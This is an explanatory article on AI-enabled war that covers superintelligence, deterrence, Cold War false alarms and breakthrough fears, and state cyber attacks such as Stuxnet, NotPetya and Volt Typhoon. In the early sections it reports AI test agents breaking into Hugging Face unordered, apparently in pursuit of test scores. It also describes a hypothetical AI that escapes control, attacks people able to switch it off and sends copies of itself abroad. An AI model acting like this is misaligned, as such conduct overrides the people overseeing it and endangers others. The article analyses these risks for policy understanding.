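# AI-enabled war: past and present scenarios, autonomous cyber operations, and how rivals respond to reports of a breakthrough

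## What AI-enabled war means and what a superintelligence would add

AI-enabled war is armed conflict, or hostile action short of it, in which artificial intelligence does part of the work that soldiers, analysts, hackers or commanders would otherwise do. Some writers use the phrase for software that sorts drone footage, some for weapons that find their own targets, and some for a hypothetical machine that could plan and run a whole campaign better than any general staff. Armed forces have used the first two for years, so there is a record to study, but claims about the third rest only on argument.

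### Assistance, autonomy and command

Much of the AI that armed forces use today assists the people who make decisions. In Project Maven, for example, which the US Department of Defense began in 2017, software scans images from drones and other sensors and marks what looks like a vehicle or a building. An analyst checks the marks, and an officer decides whether to act on them. This arrangement is commonly called a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve a machine's action. The approval is a weaker check when the officer has little time or information. An officer with an hour and a separate source of intelligence can overrule the software, but one working through a long list at twenty seconds per target probably won't. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, worry that people who fail to recognise the limits of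 AI will rely too much on its judgement, including in a crisis.

Other systems act without step-by-step orders. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that carries an explosive warhead, circles over an area until its sensor picks up an enemy radar, then dives onto it. People choose the area and when to launch, but not the individual radar. Engineers developed the Harpy in the 1980s, so this narrow kind of autonomy needs very little intelligence.

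AI agents are far more flexible. An AI agent is an AI model with tools and a goal, which carries out many steps without an instruction for each one. The model is usually a large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text and produces language, code and plans. It proposes an action, such as running a command, and ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result. The model then proposes the next action, and the cycle sometimes continues for days. An autonomous cyber operation is an intrusion into computers, or an attack on them, in which agents choose and carry out most of the steps. In July 2026 OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, was testing agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had ordered an attack on it. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*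 (2026), the episode showed a tendency in the most advanced models to put a good test score ahead of what their designers wanted.

A superintelligence in command of a war remains hypothetical. Suppose a government tells such a system to leave a rival unable to fight, and the system works out how. It designs sensors to find the rival's submarines, writes code to shut down the power grid, and prepares deceptions to confuse the rival's leaders for the few days that matter. It also decides the order of events and changes the plan when part of it fails. Officials might approve all this without being able to judge it. The scenario is invented, but its elements come from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a policy paper by an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI. The three regard superintelligence as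 more than a new weapon because its owner could use it to speed up every later military invention.

In that example, a government at least gave the order. Rendall and colleagues also consider a system that escapes human control and pursues its own aims. It could attack people without hating them, because they might stand in the way of resources it uses or be able to switch it off. It might not need its own army. They cite researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that such a system could send copies of itself to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. It could then be hard to tell, at least early on, whether a war was between states or waged by a machine.

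### Superintelligence and strategic advantage

Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A system can be superhuman in several fields and still fall well short of this definition. Chess programs have beaten world champions since 1997, and Mother Jones describes current models as superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics. A lower bar is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Rendall and colleagues define as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. For war, the relevant tasks include weapons design, hacking, intelligence analysis, persuasion and planning. War also requires steel, fuel and factory space, and sceptics of rapid change point out that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production.

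An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by a cycle in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do better research. The cycle can run through software alone, through better chips, or through faster construction of chip factories. The software cycle worries people most because it requires no physical construction. Whether it would cause an explosion depends on whether the research effort added by each improvement outweighs the growing difficulty of new discoveries, since the easy ones are made first. If it does, each doubling of capability arrives sooner than the last. If the difficulty outweighs the added effort, progress slows even with machines doing all the work.

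Rendall and colleagues report a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, whose combined estimate gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI doing so. Estimated arrival dates for AGI have since become much earlier, but such surveys measure little besides opinion.

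Speed matters militarily because of the lead it could create. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, by force if necessary. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the phrase by arguing that the first project to reach superintelligence might gain one. Smaller leads matter too. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries in most contests but still has to fear their nuclear weapons, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it doesn't have to fear even those. A state with subnuclear dominance could have the best drones and hackers in the world and still be deterred from invading Russia. Only a strategic monopoly amounts to a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power.

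An AI model is also easier to steal than a fleet of bombers, because it is a file of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies the file has the model. The thief still needs enough advanced chips to run it and may not be able to build its successor. Even so, Rendall and colleagues note an argument that espionage could make any advantage in AI short-lived.

### Why nuclear states have avoided direct war

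A nuclear state deters attack through second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. States protect this capability by hiding missiles in submarines, moving them around on lorries, and burying them in hardened silos. A counterforce strike is an attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be used. It has to work almost perfectly to be worth attempting, because a single surviving weapon can destroy a city. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 targets, and the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 200 is 0.99^200, or about 13%.

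An attacker might instead target nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, sensors and communications a government uses to decide on and order nuclear use. Without a way to send the launch order, the government could not use its missiles.

Mutual assured destruction exists when two states can each absorb a nuclear strike and still destroy the other. Neither side can win a nuclear war, and since any direct fight might grow into one, both have reason to avoid small fights as well. Nuclear-armed states have mostly avoided fighting each other, with some exceptions. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in the mountains of Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, but the governments kept both conflicts limited. Hendrycks and colleagues credit deterrence with part of the long avoidance of nuclear war. Rendall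 and colleagues, however, think it statistically near-certain that deterrence will fail in the long run. That follows if the yearly risk never falls towards zero, because even a small risk repeated for long enough approaches certainty, though this doesn't show when deterrence would fail.

A superintelligence matters to this arrangement if it could find the hidden weapons or cut the lines of command. It might matter even if it could do neither, because a government that believes its weapons are about to become vulnerable has a reason to use them early. Rendall and colleagues argue that in a crisis, an unjustified fear of a first strike can make a state ready to fire as surely as a justified one.

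### Striking early, and striking through computers

Strategists distinguish between pre-emptive and preventive attacks. A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes its rival is about to strike. The textbook case is Israel's destruction of Egypt's air force on the ground in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai, although historians still argue over whether Egypt intended to attack. A preventive attack is one a state makes now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Israel's bombing of the Iraqi reactor at Osirak in 1981 was preventive, since Iraq had no bomb. Many international lawyers accept force against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept it against a future shift in power.

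News of a rival's superintelligence would mostly raise the question of whether to act before the rival grows stronger. Some writers already want to base a deterrence regime on such prevention. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. An intelligence explosion would make it harder to distinguish prevention from preemption, which is a response to an imminent attack. Power normally shifts over years, which leaves time for diplomacy and second thoughts. If a rival's lead could become decisive within months, a government might regard the lead itself as the imminent attack.

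The sabotage might well come through computers, where three kinds of operation look alike from outside. Cyber espionage copies information, as when hackers took the records of more than 20 million people from the US government's personnel office, a theft disclosed in 2015. Pre-positioning means gaining hidden access to a rival's infrastructure in peacetime for possible use in war. American agencies said in 2024 that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had done this in American energy, water and transport networks. China denies it. A destructive cyber attack breaks something, as the Stuxnet program did when it wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010.

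All three begin with unauthorised access, and a victim who discovers an intruder can see the access but has to guess the purpose. This problem would be especially acute for an AI laboratory. Hackers inside its network might be there to copy the model weights, monitor its progress, or ruin the next training run when ordered to, and they could easily switch from one purpose to another without breaking in again.

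### Where AI stands in late 2026

Nobody has shown that superintelligence exists, and Rendall and colleagues still call it "only a theoretical possibility". But AI agents now complete tasks that take skilled people many hours. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish test tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Laboratories also say that AI does part of their research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents succeeded unaided in 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and in 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%.

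Estimates of the length of task an AI agent can handle range from a few hours in office work to a week on tests. The week-long figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the measure as the time a human expert needs for a task at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability, often half the time. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such tests favour tidy problems with checkable answers and so exaggerate what agents can do in real work. The update gives his argument some support. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon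 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If that pattern holds in war, AI should improve at hacking sooner than at strategy, because an intruder knows at once whether a break-in has worked, while a general may wait months to learn whether a plan was sound.

Whether an intelligence explosion has begun is in dispute. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They found that scores on a combined index of tests had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though people remained in control of the work. Using a similar measure, OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress, according to Mother Jones. Outsiders can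 do little to settle the dispute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

Beijing and Moscow can read the same redacted pages, and would have to interpret them using whatever their spies could add. This raises two questions. What could a superintelligence do in a war, acting for a state or for itself? And what would a rival do if it heard that someone had built one?

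## Warning computers and feared breakthroughs in the Cold War, 1950s to 1991

No government has yet had to respond to news of a rival's superintelligence, but Cold War governments dealt with two similar problems. Their computers sometimes gave false alarms of an attack, and their intelligence services sometimes warned that the other side was about to gain a decisive lead. Many of the documents are now public, and several Soviet officers talked to American interviewers in the early 1990s, so historians can compare what governments believed with what was true.

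### False alarms at NORAD, 1979 and 1980

The American missile warning system used two kinds of sensor. Satellites watched for the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars tracked the missiles a few minutes later. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) call this pairing fundamental to the design, since it let officers check one kind of evidence against another. Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters, analysed the data and passed the results to other command posts, including that of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. Officers at the command posts then conferred on whether the threat was real.

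On 9 November 1979, US warning screens showed a Soviet attack with 1,400 ballistic missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that obtains secret government records. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without him on board. William Odom, a military assistant, woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning and told him of some 250 missiles. In a second call Odom put the number at 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), published by the Archive, takes this account of the calls from Robert Gates, who later became CIA director. Gates was retelling Brzezinski's memory, which may explain why his figures differ from the one on the screens.

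NORAD staff were testing a computer with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. Many books still repeat that account, which the archive's researchers call a distortion. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force chief of staff that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but did not get the money.

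NORAD officers later said they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellite data had not confirmed any missiles. Officers had to make the same judgement in June 1980, after a 46-cent chip apparently failed at NORAD. The chip was in equipment that constantly sent test messages to the other command posts, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. The fault turned some of the zeros into twos, so Strategic Air Command saw two missiles, then 200, and bomber crews started their engines. Hart and Goldwater found that the command posts rejected the data within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers.

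Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had caught the computers' errors. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured, arguing that the same alarm during a crisis or a Soviet missile test might have led more nervous officers to launch bombers or worse. In a memorandum that autumn, later published by the National Security Archive (2019), Odom argued against firing missiles on electronic warning alone, because the warning systems were "just not good enough". Practice helped the officers, who in 1979 held 1,544 routine conferences about sensor readings and another 78 about possible threats to North America. But people who dismiss alarms every day might also dismiss a real one, and Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the staff could have handled an attack that began amid stray data.

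The November alarm also strained relations with the Soviet Union. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and American officials replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable.

### Stanislav Petrov and the September 1983 alarm

The Soviet Union had less warning time than the United States and was less able to check one sensor against another. Its radars gave leaders perhaps 15 minutes. In 1983 it brought a new satellite system into service to extend this to about 30. Shortly after midnight on 26 September that year, an alarm from one of the satellites sounded in a bunker south of Moscow, where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command. The system reported one American missile launch, then four more.

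Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think sunlight caused the false alarm. The satellite, the Malmstrom missile base in Montana and the sun were in line at that moment, and high clouds probably reflected sunlight into the infrared sensor, producing a flash that resembled a missile's exhaust. This is a reconstruction, but it fits the Soviet decision a year later to watch the same missile fields from a second angle.

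Petrov judged the alarm false, mainly because he assumed that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. According to Physics Today, he also distrusted the satellites, and nothing unusual showed on the ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later. The radars were his only independent evidence. His assumption about American strategy would have misled him if the United States had planned to open with a few missiles aimed at Soviet command posts.

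Pavel Podvig, one of the three who reconstructed the Petrov incident, later argued on his site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019) that it was less dangerous than popular accounts suggest when they say Petrov prevented a nuclear war. His source was Gennady Khromov, who had worked for the Soviet commission that oversaw the arms industry. According to Khromov, the leadership could order retaliation only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. After a warning, leaders could issue a "preliminary command", which raised the readiness of the forces and authorised the military to fire if certain conditions were met, including confirmed explosions. If he was right, an error by Petrov would have brought the Soviet Union closer to a launch but would not have triggered one. Other insiders remembered a more aggressive posture. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, said in a 1993 interview that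 the basic Soviet plan was pre-emption, because well-informed leaders doubted that their forces could absorb an American strike and still respond. His interview appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a Pentagon-funded study by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995).

### Perimeter

Soviet planners also worried that a first strike would kill the people who could order retaliation. The Soviet Union therefore built Perimeter, a system that could pass on a launch order after the leadership was dead. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand.

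The published accounts agree on most of the steps. In a crisis the General Staff would switch the system on by sending part of the unlock codes to a radio bunker. Sensors would then look for signs of nuclear explosions, such as light, shock waves and radiation. If they found any, the equipment would check whether it could still reach the General Staff. If the line stayed open and no further signs of attack came, the system would shut down after 15 minutes to an hour, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. If the line was dead, the power to launch would pass to the duty crew in the bunker. Special rockets would then fly over the missile fields for half an hour, radioing the launch order to the missiles below.

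On 13 November 1984, American intelligence watched two Soviet missiles take off 40 minutes apart but did not recognise the launches as a test of the system. Russians who had designed and operated it told Blair that the first missile was a command rocket and that its radio signal had launched the second, an SS-18 in Kazakhstan (*Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, 1993).

Accounts differ on how much people still had to do. Blair wrote that a small team carried out certain mechanical procedures and everything else was automatic. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, in an interview carried by KPBS (2009), said that a junior officer in the bunker could launch. Surikov said that he had designed a fully automatic trigger, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it and it "was never realized". *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic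 Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that General Andrian Danilevich also said the Soviets had halted automatic systems as too dangerous. Several other interviewees in the same source said that the Soviets had deployed the trigger for use only in a crisis. Surikov's account deserves some weight because he had no obvious motive to claim that his own invention was rejected. A human crew probably kept the last decision, but only declassified Russian records could settle the question.

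Thompson argued that Perimeter made the world safer. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies can wait to see whether the radar has detected missiles or a flock of geese. This is plausible and matches Khromov's description of the preliminary command. But the system also left the decision to people who would be cut off from their superiors and would rely mainly on sensor readings. And because the Soviets kept Perimeter secret, it could not deter an American strike on their leaders.

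### The Strategic Computing programme

In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing programme, partly because American officials feared that Japan would take the lead in AI through its Fifth Generation project. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* describes the programme as a ten-year, billion-dollar effort to build machines that could support human intelligence and in some cases act on their own. The money went into faster chips, new computer designs and AI software.

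DARPA chose three applications to attract the armed services. The Air Force would get an electronic assistant for pilots, the Navy a system for managing a carrier group's battles, and the Army a self-driving vehicle. Planners also set technical targets, including understanding speech in real time with a 10,000-word vocabulary, according to the Good Science Project.

By 1993 DARPA had spent more than $1 billion on the programme, and War on the Rocks describes its "eventual collapse". The vehicle learned to follow roads at low speed but coped badly with open country, and the Army lost interest. Research on parallel computers and speech recognition advanced, but the programme did not produce the general machine intelligence that DARPA wanted. A rival that took the 1983 plans as a forecast would have badly overestimated American military AI in 1993.

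### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

The missile gap was an overestimate of this kind. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it put Sputnik, the first satellite, into orbit. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence estimated in August 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, and other politicians accused President Eisenhower of letting the United States fall behind.

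The missile gap favoured the United States. In September 1961, using photographs from the first Corona spy satellites, American analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Historians usually count four operational launchers at Plesetsk, the main Soviet base. The United States had several dozen by then, as well as a much larger bomber force. Akhromeev later told Hines and colleagues that even in 1962 the Soviet Union could not have responded massively to an American attack, and that it gained this ability only in the late 1960s.

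The United States responded to the imagined gap by speeding up its own missile programmes, placing shorter-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey, and eventually deploying 1,000 Minuteman missiles. It did not attack the Soviet Union, because Eisenhower had rejected preventive war as a policy in the mid-1950s, his bombers could already devastate the country, and secret U-2 flights gave him grounds to doubt the most frightening forecasts.

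During the Berlin crisis of 1961, after the missile gap had vanished, the White House adviser Carl Kaysen studied a surprise strike on the small Soviet long-range nuclear force. On paper, the United States had nearly the advantage that later writers imagine a superintelligence would give. Kennedy did not use it. Nobody could promise him that the strike would destroy every weapon, and Soviet missiles and bombers within range of Western Europe could have killed millions of people there even if none reached America.

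### Whether to bomb China's nuclear programme, 1963 to 1969

In China's case the feared nuclear programme was real and close to success. Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China might be uncontrollable. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, his envoy at the test-ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson found from declassified papers that American officials also considered air strikes and sabotage by teams from Taiwan.

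Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued in 1964 that a few Chinese bombs would not much change the balance of power, since the United States could still destroy China. Air strikes might miss unknown sites and would at best delay China's program by a few years. On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that letting China test was better than attacking without provocation. They left open joint action with Moscow, but none followed, and China exploded its first bomb on 16 October.

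American analysts had seen the test site in satellite photographs, but they expected a plutonium bomb. China used uranium, which the analysts had not thought it could yet enrich in sufficient quantity. An attack based on their best estimate might have destroyed the wrong buildings and started a war without stopping China from getting the bomb.

Five years later Moscow asked how the United States would respond if Soviet forces destroyed China's nuclear sites. Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, put the question to a State Department official over lunch on 18 August 1969. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on the Ussuri river that March, and China had already tested a hydrogen bomb. American officials signalled that they would be deeply concerned by such a strike. Historians still disagree over whether Moscow was planning one or trying to frighten Beijing into negotiating. China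 dispersed its leaders and prepared for war, but it also agreed to border talks, which began in October. With talks under way, Moscow had less to gain from an attack that might miss some of China's weapons and start a long land war against a vast population.

### Operation RYAN and Able Archer 83

Soviet leaders grew more afraid of an American first strike in the early 1980s. According to the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, said in 1981 that the agency's "main objective" was now to avoid missing the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The resulting intelligence effort was called Operation RYAN, after the Russian initials for a nuclear missile attack.

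Photographs could not show whether the West intended to attack, so KGB officers in Western capitals looked for indirect signs. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, later published some of their instructions. They told officers to count lit windows at government buildings at night, watch for unusual blood drives, and follow the movements of senior officials. Gordievsky said that officers reported alarming signs they did not believe in, because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow could then treat those reports as confirmation of its fears.

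The KGB also had a computer model that compared the two superpowers using some 40,000 weighted pieces of military, economic and political data. It fixed the American score at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. Soviet analysts thought their country was safe at 60 and dangerously inferior at 40. In 1984 its score was 45. These figures come from a secret 1990 study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviewed American intelligence for the White House. People had chosen the weights, so the score was less exact than it looked, and a low result would have confirmed what they already feared.

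In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* reports that Soviet forces raised their readiness and suspended air traffic. On 9 November American satellites photographed fully armed MiG-23 fighters on alert in East Germany, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, which draws on the papers of Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Europe. Perroots advised against raising the American alert level in response, and the exercise ended a few days later.

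How close this came to war is still disputed. The CIA concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. But the 1990 study, as quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), found that the United States may have accidentally put relations "on a hair trigger". Soviet witnesses also disagree. Akhromeev told Hines and colleagues that the General Staff had not considered war imminent and that Gordievsky, who could not have known its thinking, had lied to improve his standing in the West. But General Gelii Batenin, who had worked for Akhromeev, could not recall a tenser period since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. More recently, the historian Simon Miles has argued that the alert was limited and that later writers exaggerated the danger.

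The evidence indicates that the fear of attack was real and that some Soviet forces took precautions, but it does not show that anyone in Moscow was about to order a strike. Akhromeev said that a decision would have taken so long that the Soviet Union could only have responded to an attack, and by 1981 the General Staff had concluded that any use of nuclear weapons would be catastrophic. Batenin's interview is more disturbing. He said that Soviet forces listened to NATO's nuclear communications, believed they would recognise a release order, and would have wanted to strike first if they detected one. Mistaking an exercise that rehearsed such orders for a real attack would therefore have been dangerous.

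### The Soviet response to the Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which the press called Star Wars, studied lasers and interceptors that might destroy missiles in flight. Soviet planners had reason to fear even an imperfect defence. One that stopped 90% of warheads would let through 100 from an attack of 1,000, but only five if an American first strike had left the Soviet Union with 50.

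SDI remained a research programme and produced no working shield. Podvig studied the Soviet response in the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an official of the Communist Party's Central Committee. He found that the arms industry used the American plan to win approval in 1985 for large missile-defence and space-weapons programmes, many of which consisted of existing projects. Soviet officials likewise said, in interviews quoted by Burr and Savranskaya, that industry often delivered more weapons than the armed forces requested. According to Podvig, Soviet experts had concluded by about 1987 that a useful shield was far off and that decoys and similar measures could defeat it at much lower cost.

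So the Soviet Union had no need to attack, because its missiles could still reach the United States and it had years to adapt them if the United States ever deployed the shield. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev dropped his demand that limits on SDI accompany a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and the two sides signed the treaty that December. Akhromeev remained uneasy, telling Hines and colleagues that cheap countermeasures were available but would undermine stability, and that any side that became invulnerable would press its advantage.

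### Counting missiles and judging software

Satellites showed that the missile gap was false because early intercontinental missiles needed large launch sites that were hard to hide. A satellite can also photograph the data centre that holds an AI model and help analysts estimate the building's electricity use, but it can't show what the model can do. A developer could improve the model greatly without changing the building. A rival would be left with spies and published test results, and would be tempted to fill the gaps with weak signs such as lit windows.

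Rivals might also have less time to check reports of an AI breakthrough. The first Corona photographs arrived in 1960, before the Soviet Union could have built the 500 missiles in the American forecast. In an intelligence explosion, a lead might become decisive before comparable evidence existed.

Even weapons that satellites could count were open to misreading. Soviet officers studied photographs of American missile silos and saw that the silos were close together and relatively poorly protected from above. According to Burr and Savranskaya, the officers inferred that missiles so hard to protect from an attack must be meant for a first strike.

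## State cyber attacks directed by people, from Stuxnet to the present

Outsiders cannot count cyber weapons by satellite, but they can measure the damage from attacks. Until very recently, people planned and carried out almost every step, so past attacks give a baseline for judging what AI agents might add. Governments have not published what their operations cost, so outsiders know more about how long the attackers needed and how much harm they did.

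### Stuxnet at Natanz

The makers of Stuxnet wanted to slow Iran's nuclear programme without bombing it. They tried to wreck the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enriched uranium at the Natanz plant. Former officials have told journalists that the United States and Israel were responsible, though neither government has formally admitted it. In a chapter on the attack, Morton describes Stuxnet as the centrepiece of a wider American campaign called Olympic Games.

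Researchers at the security company Symantec traced the work back to 2005, but most of the known damage came in late 2009 and early 2010, when Iran had to replace about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. American officials reportedly believed they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years. Outside analysts doubted this, because Iran replaced the machines within months and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

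Stuxnet also spread much further than its designers can have wanted. It reached about 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran, but damaged few of them because its designers had restricted the destructive part to machinery like that at Natanz. A Belarusian security company discovered it in June 2010, which allowed Iran to clean its systems. Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and international security, later calculated that the operation very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost the defenders. She also thought that both sides valued the stakes about a hundred times more than the money, so the expense probably mattered little to either.

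### The attacks on Ukraine's power grid

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. The United States later charged officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over this attack and the one that followed. Russia denies involvement. The hackers probably wanted to make Ukrainians doubt that their government could protect them, although some analysts also saw the attack as a rehearsal for later ones.

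The hackers had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months before the blackout, which lasted six hours at most. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, which they could do because the equipment was old enough to have manual controls. Repairing the companies' computers took much longer.

A year later, on 17 December 2016, hackers shut down a substation north of Kyiv and cut about a fifth of the capital's electricity for roughly an hour. This time they had automated more of the attack. Joe Slowik, then at the industrial security company Dragos, concluded that they had meant to cause lasting physical damage when engineers restored the power, but errors in their program prevented it. If he is right, the attackers spent months preparing an operation whose most important part failed. Russian missiles and drones have done far more damage to the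 same grid since October 2022, and some of the power stations they hit took months to repair.

### NotPetya

According to the American and British governments, the GRU released NotPetya in June 2017. The program looked like ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but paying did not restore the files. Its purpose was to disrupt Ukraine, where it disabled computers at banks, ministries, hospitals and power companies on the eve of a national holiday.

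The attackers had needed only a few months, and by April they were inside a Ukrainian firm whose accounting software much of the country used to pay its taxes. Foreign companies with Ukrainian offices used the software too, so NotPetya spread through their networks to other countries within hours of its release. The Danish shipping group Maersk lost nearly all its computers and put the cost at up to $300 million. It rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion, which made NotPetya the most expensive cyber attack until then.

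Some of the damage was in Russia, where the state oil company Rosneft was among the victims. Much of the rest was in countries that Russia was not fighting, and several of them responded by imposing sanctions or publicly blaming Russia. Ukraine made no concessions. It is still unclear whether the officers in charge misjudged how far the program would spread or did not care.

### Viasat

About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, a cyber attack disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe. The modems were part of a network that the American company Viasat owned and the Ukrainian armed forces used. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The attack was almost certainly meant to disrupt Ukrainian communications as the invasion began. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with 5,800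 wind turbines, though they kept producing electricity.

Viasat stabilised the network within days but had to ship nearly 30,000 replacement modems over the following weeks. It is not publicly known how long the attackers had prepared. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, first described a huge loss of communications, but later said the armed forces had relied mainly on other links and kept the satellite service as a backup. Starlink terminals, which connect to a different satellite network, began to arrive four days after the attack. Russia's cyber attack was unexpected, well timed and wide in effect, but its army still failed to take Kyiv.

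### Hidden access for a later war

The Viasat attack worked on the first morning of the war because the attackers had prepared it in peacetime. Many of the American infrastructure operators that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon hacked had little worth stealing, so American agencies think the group was also preparing for a wartime attack. They warned in February 2024 that it had entered some of the networks at least five years earlier. The hackers kept access to a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, for ten months in 2023, according to TechRadar's *NSA says Volt Typhoon was 'not successful' at persisting in critical infrastructure*.

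American accounts differ on whether the campaign is still working. In July 2025 Kristina Walter, an official at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, said that the hackers had "really failed" to stay hidden. But Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, said in a briefing reported on SoylentNews that a closely related group was still breaking into American utilities in 2025 and taking information useful only for disruption or destruction. Dragos sells protection to such utilities, so his claim calls for some caution, but other evidence also suggests that Walter spoke too soon. When the FBI dismantled one of Volt Typhoon's networks of hijacked devices in December 2023, the group was already building another, and it later expanded its use, according to research by the telecoms company Lumen reported in Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise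 control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026) reports that the new network's targets were concentrated in Hawaii, California and Texas, which Lumen interpreted as preparation to disrupt networks connected with the Indo-Pacific.

China's national virus response centre answered in 2024 that American agencies had invented the Volt Typhoon story to win money from Congress. But the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, and that the Americans present took this as a veiled admission.

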